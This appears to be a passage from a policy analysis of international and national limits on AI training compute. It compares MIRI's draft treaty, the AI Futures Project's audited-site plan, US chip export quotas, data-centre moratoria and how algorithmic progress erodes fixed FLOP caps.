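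The 16-chip limit is strict by the standard of today's largest runs, and it makes sense only alongside the 10^24 ban. If governments set the ban at 10^26 instead, they could allow 1,600 unmonitored chips and a violator would still need four years to reach it. Inspectors would find that limit far easier to enforce, because a cluster of that size draws more than two megawatts and needs a proper computer room. Scher and colleagues have considered lowering the limit to eight chips, although they already expect 16 to be difficult to enforce.

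### The audited sites of Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a different arrangement, called Plan A. It is written as a story about the years up to 2040, but the group presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and move them into data centres that each country opens to the other's auditors. The plan calls these sites "whitesites", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario.

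Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek could continue to train and sell models at these sites. The two governments would set a ceiling on the models' capabilities and raise it at the same time in both countries. To keep models from leaving the sites, outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people at the doors for storage devices. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready.

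The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5% could be a huge amount of hardware. The plan's supplement on secret projects, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), estimates with 80% probability that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

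At the speed and utilisation used for the 16-chip limit, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. They would draw roughly 2 gigawatts if they used as much power as H100s, so a government hiding them would probably have to spread them over many places, and making them work together would be difficult. MIRI's draft would still treat a reserve of this size as a failure. It argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

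Plan A tolerates the missing share because it relies on staying ahead of whoever holds it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage, mainly because the project would have so little compute. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has around 200 million at the start of 2029. The two countries would therefore have to finish their AI safety work before a secret project could catch up.

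That calculation depends on the secret project not learning too much from everyone else. One of the plan's authors acknowledged in the same discussion that better methods would spread to hidden laboratories, while the chips in audited sites would not. The plan therefore slows research into methods and lets the declared sites grow. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, has called the result "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn all those chips to capability research if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's draft carries a smaller version of this risk because it lets existing chips survive. If those chips and the factories were destroyed, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

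Auditing a site also doesn't settle what may happen inside it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that *AI 2040* explains in detail how to make compute visible to both governments but says little about how they would decide what to do with it, and contains "no actual decision procedures". This gap matters most when the two governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors from both countries must approve each supervised run in writing, so a disagreement stops the run. Plan A needs both governments to keep agreeing on a higher ceiling, and auditors can't help them reach that agreement.

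Better training methods could also weaken any rule about large sites. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter argued that researchers who communicate freely would probably discover methods that make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that watching the giant data centres would then achieve little. Another participant answered that Plan A does try to slow such research, and a third said that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. If that figure is roughly right, controlling the sites also slows the discovery of methods that would make them unnecessary, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence for it. The risk of such a discovery would grow with every year the agreement lasted.

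### Reserves for training

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, would reduce the number of places where training is possible. Writing in Mint in 2026, they proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips designed to run approved ones. Some of these chips would have a model's weights built into their circuits. As older chips left service, the world would lose its capacity for large training runs, but people could still use AI.

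MIRI's licensed sites would mostly run existing models for customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training in every building. In the Berkeley scheme, training-capable chips could remain in use in "internationally governed scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work and do it openly. Once the older chips were gone, inspectors could concentrate on the preserves and the chip factories, because hardware elsewhere would be of little use for training. A chip with one model built into it couldn't even run the later versions that reinforcement learning produces, although it could still generate text for training another model.

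The professors' article does not specify who would admit projects to a reserve or how many chips it would hold. The reserve's size could limit the scale of training runs. With 1,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s at 50% utilisation, researchers could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days but would need about 32 years for one of 5 × 10^26. Inspectors would not need to judge whether each experiment was secretly a frontier run, since the reserve would be too small for one.

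The professors concede that, in the years before the older chips disappear, a pause might not last unless governments first take a thorough census of those chips. Their plan therefore needs much the same search as MIRI's, but they worry less about what it might miss. They think training models well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

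### What counts as one site

All these schemes need a test for which chips count as part of the same site. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts one or more nearby buildings as a single data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings are usually within 10 kilometres of each other and need not be joined by a network. This definition works for a catalogue, but a developer could escape a legal limit based on it by giving each building a different hardware owner and operator.

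Under MIRI's definition, chips form one cluster, whoever owns them, if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if a network lets them work on the same task. A cluster must be in a declared facility if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. An undeclared building can therefore hold two standard eight-chip H100 servers, but three would have to be in a declared facility. The memory limit makes it harder to train a large model across many small groups of slower chips.

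Five companies might each rent space in the same building for a single eight-chip server. None of them comes near the limit, but together they have 40 chips in one place, which makes them a covered cluster even if no cable connects the machines. Counting the chips together closes an obvious loophole, but it also catches innocent tenants, who can't know what their neighbours have bought. A workable law would probably make the building's operator count the chips, since the operator supplies the power and decides who moves in. It would also need to define how far a "place" extends, because the draft gives no distance and some campuses cover several square kilometres.

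Chips in different towns are harder to classify. If a company has 12 chips in each of two offices, the 24 count as one cluster if the link between them is fast enough or if they train a model together over a slower one. An inspector can measure the link's speed, but to find out whether the chips are working together, the inspector has to know what they are computing. A site rule was supposed to make that unnecessary for undeclared chips. So far, slow links have been a serious handicap. The largest successful run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

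A developer could get around the ban by linking two licensed sites, even though both are monitored. It could split a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP evenly between them and report 6 × 10^23 at each, below the ban's threshold. The authority would have to add up the compute for each run across all sites, so each site's licence should require its operator to disclose any work it shares with other sites.

Article V makes no exception for armed forces, though they would have the strongest reasons to refuse inspection. An exception would be hard to limit, because a government could run its most advanced training on a military base. The draft makes inspection somewhat easier to accept by asking governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that foreign inspectors could enter one building without seeing the rest of the base. The register could also stay secret. Under the START I treaty of 1991,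 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. But a warship with one large rack of AI chips would be over the limit, and inspectors could hardly count on reaching it within 12 hours.

A university would have less to hide but might find the rule more inconvenient. Suppose three departments have 16, 16 and eight H100s in separate buildings. Each group is legal on its own, but a campus network faster than 25 gigabits per second would make them one cluster of 40. The university would have to move the chips to a monitored data centre and let its researchers log in remotely, which would suit most of them but not those who study the hardware. It could instead slow the links between the departments, but the draft forbids reassigning chips to get a cluster below the limit, so an inspector who found three small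 groups would need to check whether they had ever been a single cluster.

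## Limits by country and region

Governments have tried to limit how much computing power a country or region can hold. The United States adopted quotas on advanced chip sales to most foreign countries but never enforced them. Singapore, New York and Texas have halted or delayed new data centres. None of these governments was mainly trying to limit training, and with one exception in the American rule, they let owners train any model on the chips they had.

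### The American chip quotas

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The bureau's official notice, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), made the rule effective on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, had no quota. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could expect a refusal, as could any company headquartered in one of them, wherever it wanted to build. Each of the remaining countries, about 120 according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*, had a quota.

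The quotas used a unit called total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed. Officials therefore don't have to choose a number format, but the quota doesn't account for the speed a developer gains by switching to 8 bits.

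Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and the end of 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts that to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as enough to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States could double its limit.

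The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) makes each country's quota a running total that excludes chips that arrived before 2025. Once a country reached its quota, the agency would refuse further licences. Only fairly powerful chips counted, generally those with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The law firm also pointed out that every country in the group had the same allocation, so India could import no more than Malta.

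A country could have more than 50,000 chips in total, because the rule had separate limits for small buyers and for companies the US had vetted. The training times below assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
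| All ordinary licensed buyers together, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| The same buyers, if their government signs an agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One vetted company, at the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One vetted company, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

A vetted company had to meet standards for security and ownership, and its government needed an agreement with the United States. Its chips didn't count toward the country's quota, and the text set no limit on how many companies could qualify. Small orders didn't count either, because the agency counted only licensed chips. Thirty small buyers taking their full allowance would have brought in 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than the three-year quota. The quota therefore mostly limited large buyers that the United States had not vetted.

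Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a broader approval to build in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within that group of countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100-equivalents would have needed at least 500,000 there. It could have put 250,000 in middle-group countries, spread over at least four of them because each was limited to 70,000. Because the limits were percentages, a company that doubled its total could also double what it held abroad.

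One clause barred companies with either kind of approval from doing any of the training for a model above the rule's threshold outside the United States and its partners, unless the agency gave permission. The threshold applied to models with unpublished weights. It started at 10^26 operations and would rise as the best openly published models improved. Companies could still run such models for customers anywhere their approval covered.

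It could also fine-tune the model there, using up to 25% of the operations used in the original training. For example, after pre-training a model in Texas with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, it could have used another 10^26 FLOP to fine-tune it in Malaysia. If officials had counted reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, the allowance might have been enough for all of the reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek spent only about a fifth of R1's budget on the later stages. The clause also doesn't appear to have applied to ordinary licensed buyers, who together could have held enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in two months.

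### Why the quotas went and what replaced them

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reported that the administration also complained of damage to US diplomatic relations. Finance News Network reported that the Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and that Nvidia and Oracle warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Seven Republican senators made much the same argument. An Oracle executive also objected that the rule grouped Israel with Yemen.

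The objection to the grouping seems fair, since one figure for 120 countries can't reflect their size or how much the US government trusts them. The warning about Chinese suppliers is harder to assess, because it depends on how many good chips China could have spared for export, and the US dropped the quotas before any country could reach its limit.

The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on rented computing power formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the approvals for data-centre companies, among other provisions. The rescission also removed the clause on where approved companies could train models.

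The new rule sets no national quotas, so Poland, which had a quota of 50,000 chips under the old rule, no longer has one. The US already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China or another embargoed country wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but buyers there with US headquarters need no licence if they report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

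The new rule goes further than the quotas did because it can apply to chips installed long ago. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre can need authorisation for these chips if it starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them. Operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

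The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Whether a licence is required now depends mainly on who uses the chips. What they compute matters only for the exemption covering recommendation systems. For example, a Chinese company would need a licence to run a chatbot at a site where an Indian company could train a model of any size without one.

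China itself has a different kind of quota, which rises with American sales instead of setting a fixed total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. One condition is that shipments of a product to those destinations can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States.

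### Halts on new data centres

State and local governments have mostly restricted data centres to protect electricity supplies, water and neighbours. The largest halt began in Texas on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centres before connecting any more. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), developers must disclose their financing, owners, power and water use, and plans for dealing with noise and traffic.

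Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand is 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the data centres' share would power about 300 million H100s, more than the entire world has at the start of 2029 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Developers will surely never build much of the requested capacity, and an audit could help separate real projects from speculative ones.

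The order applies to data centres of every size and type, including cryptocurrency mines, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It probably doesn't apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider such options. Most large projects had just put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first study of how much power each could have. The developer of a 100-megawatt site would have committed $5 million by 24 July and learned ten days later that ERCOT was postponing the study.

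The governor's order has no end date. By 14 August, the state planned to audit up to 300 projects on a revised timetable (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). It is unclear whether the state has finished the audits. On 9 November, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) still opened with the governor's directive.

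In June, New York's legislature passed a bill to freeze permits for data centers above 20 megawatts for 12 months. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) described it as potentially the first statewide moratorium in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, and on 14 July she issued a narrower executive order for sites of 50 megawatts or more.

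New York's environmental department will issue no discretionary permits for such data centers for up to a year, unless it had already judged the application complete. The halt is to end once the state settles its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). Maine nearly acted first, but its governor vetoed a bill in April that would have stopped data centers of 20 megawatts or more. That halt would have lasted until November 2027, according to Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*.

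*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 14 state legislatures had considered bills to restrict data centres by July, but that cities and counties had enacted most of the limits. Seattle, for example, stopped approving sites for new data centres while it studies their effects. Several places rescinded or replaced their local halts after developers challenged them in court, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

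The federal proposal is the one most directly about AI. Senator Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on 24 June. The bills would pause the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. They would not restrict which models companies train in existing data centres. Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders introduced a separate bill in September that would halt training above a compute threshold.

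In Singapore, a temporary halt on new data centres became a lasting system of rationing. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped new ones on state land already in use. Existing centres, which were using about 7% of the country's electricity, continued to operate. After lifting the pause in January 2022, the government held a competition for a small amount of new capacity instead of returning to open approval. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, chosen partly for their energy efficiency, and in 2024 it promised at least another 300 megawatts. Meanwhile, developers built heavily across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

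### How much training these limits prevent

A national chip quota would have to be very small to cap training. At 40% utilisation, about 8,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a quota meant to prevent such runs would have to be lower than that. The Diffusion Rule's basic quota was six times as large. The same chips would also have to serve every hospital, bank and ministry that wanted to use AI on local hardware, so a quota that small would restrict inference as much as training.

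The size limits on new buildings are also too high to prevent large runs. A site just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could hold about 36,000 H100s, enough to perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times the compute used for Llama 3.1. Even the legislature's 20-megawatt limit would have allowed about 14,500 chips, enough for a run slightly larger than Llama 3.1's in the same time. Lawmakers concerned about the grid had no reason to set a lower limit, because smaller sites put less strain on it.

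A halt also doesn't freeze the capacity of existing sites. If the next generation of chips performs twice as many operations per watt, an owner can double a building's computing power without using more electricity. Companies can also move chips from serving customers to training. If one of Dean and Larsen's hypothetical companies raised the share of its compute used to improve models from 20% to 66%, it would more than triple that work without adding chips. It would lose revenue from customers, but a halt that made computing power scarce would not prevent this.

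A nationwide halt would still have some effect. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the top ten models grew about 4.5-fold a year and that larger numbers of chips accounted for 40% of that growth. On those figures, a fixed number of chips would have reduced the growth to roughly 2.5-fold a year, assuming that chips kept getting faster and training runs kept getting longer at the same rates. The slowdown would not begin at once, because companies could keep adding chips to buildings they had already finished. A halt by one state would do much less. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment out of the state.

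### Zones meant to attract data centres

Some places governments have set aside for AI are meant to speed up construction. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "special compute zones" where the federal government would help companies quickly get permits and power for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Britain's AI Growth Zones similarly offer easier planning permission and better access to the grid. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

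A company that dislikes the terms in a special compute zone can build elsewhere under the ordinary rules, whereas a licensing law would forbid it to put a large cluster outside licensed sites. The zones also add a great deal of capacity. Five gigawatts would power about 3.6 million H100s, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in four days at 40% utilisation.

A government that provides land or power for AI training could make a later cap easier to enforce, because it can ask for something in return. The Institute for Progress has suggested asking for stronger security. A lease could also require the tenant to admit inspectors, keep records of large runs or install a way to stop them. But the lease would bind only the tenant. A company with its own land and gas turbines could refuse it, and in Texas that company could probably build without waiting for the governor's audit.

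## Setting, revising and ending a cap

National quotas and building halts still allow very large training runs because officials chose the numbers for other reasons. A cap on training itself has to be low enough to stop dangerous runs, and the people who have tried to draft one admit that nobody knows how low that is.

### Choosing the number

MIRI's draft treaty would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have prohibited training models that were already somewhat behind the frontier in 2025. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

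MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Developers can, however, estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

It is much harder to translate a dangerous ability into a number of FLOP. Researchers have found scaling laws that predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next token as its training compute grows, but nobody can say how good at guessing a model must be to run an AI laboratory on its own. Their predictions also depend on training methods and data staying the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI describes its choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available when the treaty starts, is too little to produce superintelligence.

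MIRI justifies a low cap by comparing the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake. The comparison works because a cap set too high might allow a catastrophe that nobody can undo, whereas useful models delayed by a cap set too low could still be built later. This is a good reason to choose a low number, but it supports 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as 10^24.

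Practical concerns narrow the range a little. The monitoring level should not be so low that hobbyists cross it by accident. Inspectors would prefer high figures, because 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are far easier to spot than 1,000 chips working on 10^24. MIRI gave this little weight. The choice also depends on the treaty's purpose. A government worried about unemployment might want a number so low that no new model ever surpassed the existing ones. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence, and it stays below today's frontier because it can't tell how far above the frontier the danger begins.

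Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues report, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits any further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. If DeepSeek used a fifth of R1's training compute on the later stages of training, that was about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times what the draft would allow. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

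Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ban at 10^24, with regulation starting at 10^21. The treaty would also have prohibited possessing or using models above the 10^24 limit, including the 50 to 100 that MIRI's draft would let people keep. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed that the United States and Britain adopt national caps first, with the treaty to follow.

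Miotti's and MIRI's drafts both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, although training methods improved between the two. If they improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could do what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. MIRI's cap would then be nine times looser than Miotti's was when he wrote it.

### Why a fixed number weakens

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a run at the cap becomes equivalent to a larger run with the original methods:

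**equivalent compute after *t* years = cap × *g*^*t***

If *g* is 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP will, after three years, allow a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, about two-thirds of the compute for Llama 3.1. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, so the two trends together cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year.

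The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute required for a given performance halves about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts this to 2.83-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a study of open models that found about threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

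Other estimates are much higher. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, settled on about 6.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of tenfold once reinforcement learning is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two- and fiftyfold. The estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is higher still. How well a cap of 10^24 FLOP worked would depend heavily on which estimate is right.

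| Yearly improvement | Source of the estimate | What 10^24 FLOP would match after three years | Cap needed by then to allow no extra capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6.3-fold | Lifland | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

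The sixtyfold estimate measures how fast cheaper models reach a level that another model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so they may progress faster than the leaders. Under a low cap, every developer would at first be catching up with the large models trained before the cap, so the high rate could apply for a while. It would presumably fall once the new models caught up and there were no stronger models to learn from.

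Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and researchers replace benchmarks as soon as models master them, so few models can be compared over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that if one model matches another with a fifth of the compute and comes out a month later, careless use of the paper's method could produce an improvement of 5^12 a year, or more than 240 million-fold.

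The estimates may also not hold under a cap, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. If most progress works like this, developers gained much of it by training larger models, and a cap would slow further progress.

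Negotiators shouldn't count on that, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold in MIRI's ban. Better data, which also helps small models, may account for much of the improvement. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI's writer adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if all improvement comes from scale.

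### Lowering the cap or restricting research

Freezing the size of training runs would stop only part of AI progress. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, the combined effect is equal to a fifteenfold increase in compute, and a freeze would leave about 40% of that growth, measured in doublings. With Lifland's figures of 6.3-fold for methods and 4.5-fold for compute, it would leave 55%.

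Miotti would keep lowering the cap, since his draft states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Ordinary progress of threefold a year amounts to less than 10% in a month, which hardly calls for emergency powers, but a sudden discovery might. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

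An unchanged FLOP cap loosens as algorithms become more efficient, and either government could block a reduction. Negotiators could instead schedule a cut every year that would take effect unless both governments voted to cancel it. They would still have to guess the size of the cut. If they divided the cap by three each year while algorithms became ten times more efficient, the cap would in effect more than triple every year.

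Lowering the cap also soon becomes impractical. If the ban's threshold had to fall threefold a year, it would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and a single unmonitored H100 could reach the lower figure in about 230 days. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to attempt.

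Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods, although they admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. The treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved techniques, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only those. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The rule would also cover new kinds of AI that need few chips, because a compute cap would be useless against them.

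Whether restricting research is worth the drawbacks depends on how long the cap has to last. For a cap of a year or two, negotiators could set the initial limit three to nine times lower and leave research unrestricted. A cap meant to last for decades, as MIRI's might, can't work without control over methods, because no schedule of cuts could keep up with improvements in methods for that long.

### What compute misses

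Training compute was a better guide to capability when developers spent nearly all of it on pre-training. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share, and a FLOP spent on it may add much more or much less capability than a FLOP spent on pre-training. Companies publish too little for outsiders to work out the difference. Training compute is also an unreliable way to compare models from different years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

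MIRI's draft counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and self-play, because it defines training to include them. It does not limit inference. The owner of a finished model can often get better results by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies, and can use it to generate training data for a smaller model. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan depends on AI continuing to need large training runs. If someone had already trained a model able to automate AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive inspections. They give this as a reason to act early.

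These gaps make FLOP a poor measure for fine adjustments to AI progress. A low cap still has some value as an outer limit, because a weak model usually stays weak even when it reasons for a long time. The gaps matter more for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which would allow models that are already very capable and could become dangerous with enough inference.

The experiments that a cap on each run leaves out also make up most of a company's research. Final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, according to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Developers could also split a large run into several smaller ones.)

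### Limiting something else

The AI Futures Project would divide all of a company's compute, including what those experiments use, into 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capability work. Publishing the safety research is meant to save auditors from having to distinguish it from capability research, because a company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. The project would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, because they might otherwise run their safety experiments on outdated systems to protect their secrets.

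To model the effect, the group assumes that the rule starts once AI can do all of a company's software engineering and that the safety research adds as much capability as another 5% of compute would. The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes self-accelerating AI progress about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If cutting compute tenfold also makes progress five times slower, a rough calculation suggests that a company that went from the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example to an effective 10% would progress at a little over a quarter of the speed. Work that would have taken 18 months would take about five and a half years, provided the company bought no more chips in the meantime.

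The group would eventually prefer to cap risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow each company about 1% a month. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% in around 17 months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The group knows its limit is high, but in its example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk.

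A cap on risk rather than compute share would give a company a reason to slow down only when its work was dangerous, and the company could choose a safer training method instead. But an assessor can hardly prove that the risk is 1% a month and not 2%, whereas auditors who disagree about a compute share can count the chips. Companies would press for lower risk estimates, and a hostile government could use higher ones to punish a company it disliked.

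Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure in November 2026. Business Standard reports that he wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. He gave no figure or starting date. Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

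**perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)**

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so Pachocki's limit would be a floor. Better methods wouldn't weaken it, because an efficient small model would reach the floor just as an inefficient large one would. Developers can also measure perplexity during a run and stop before reaching the floor.

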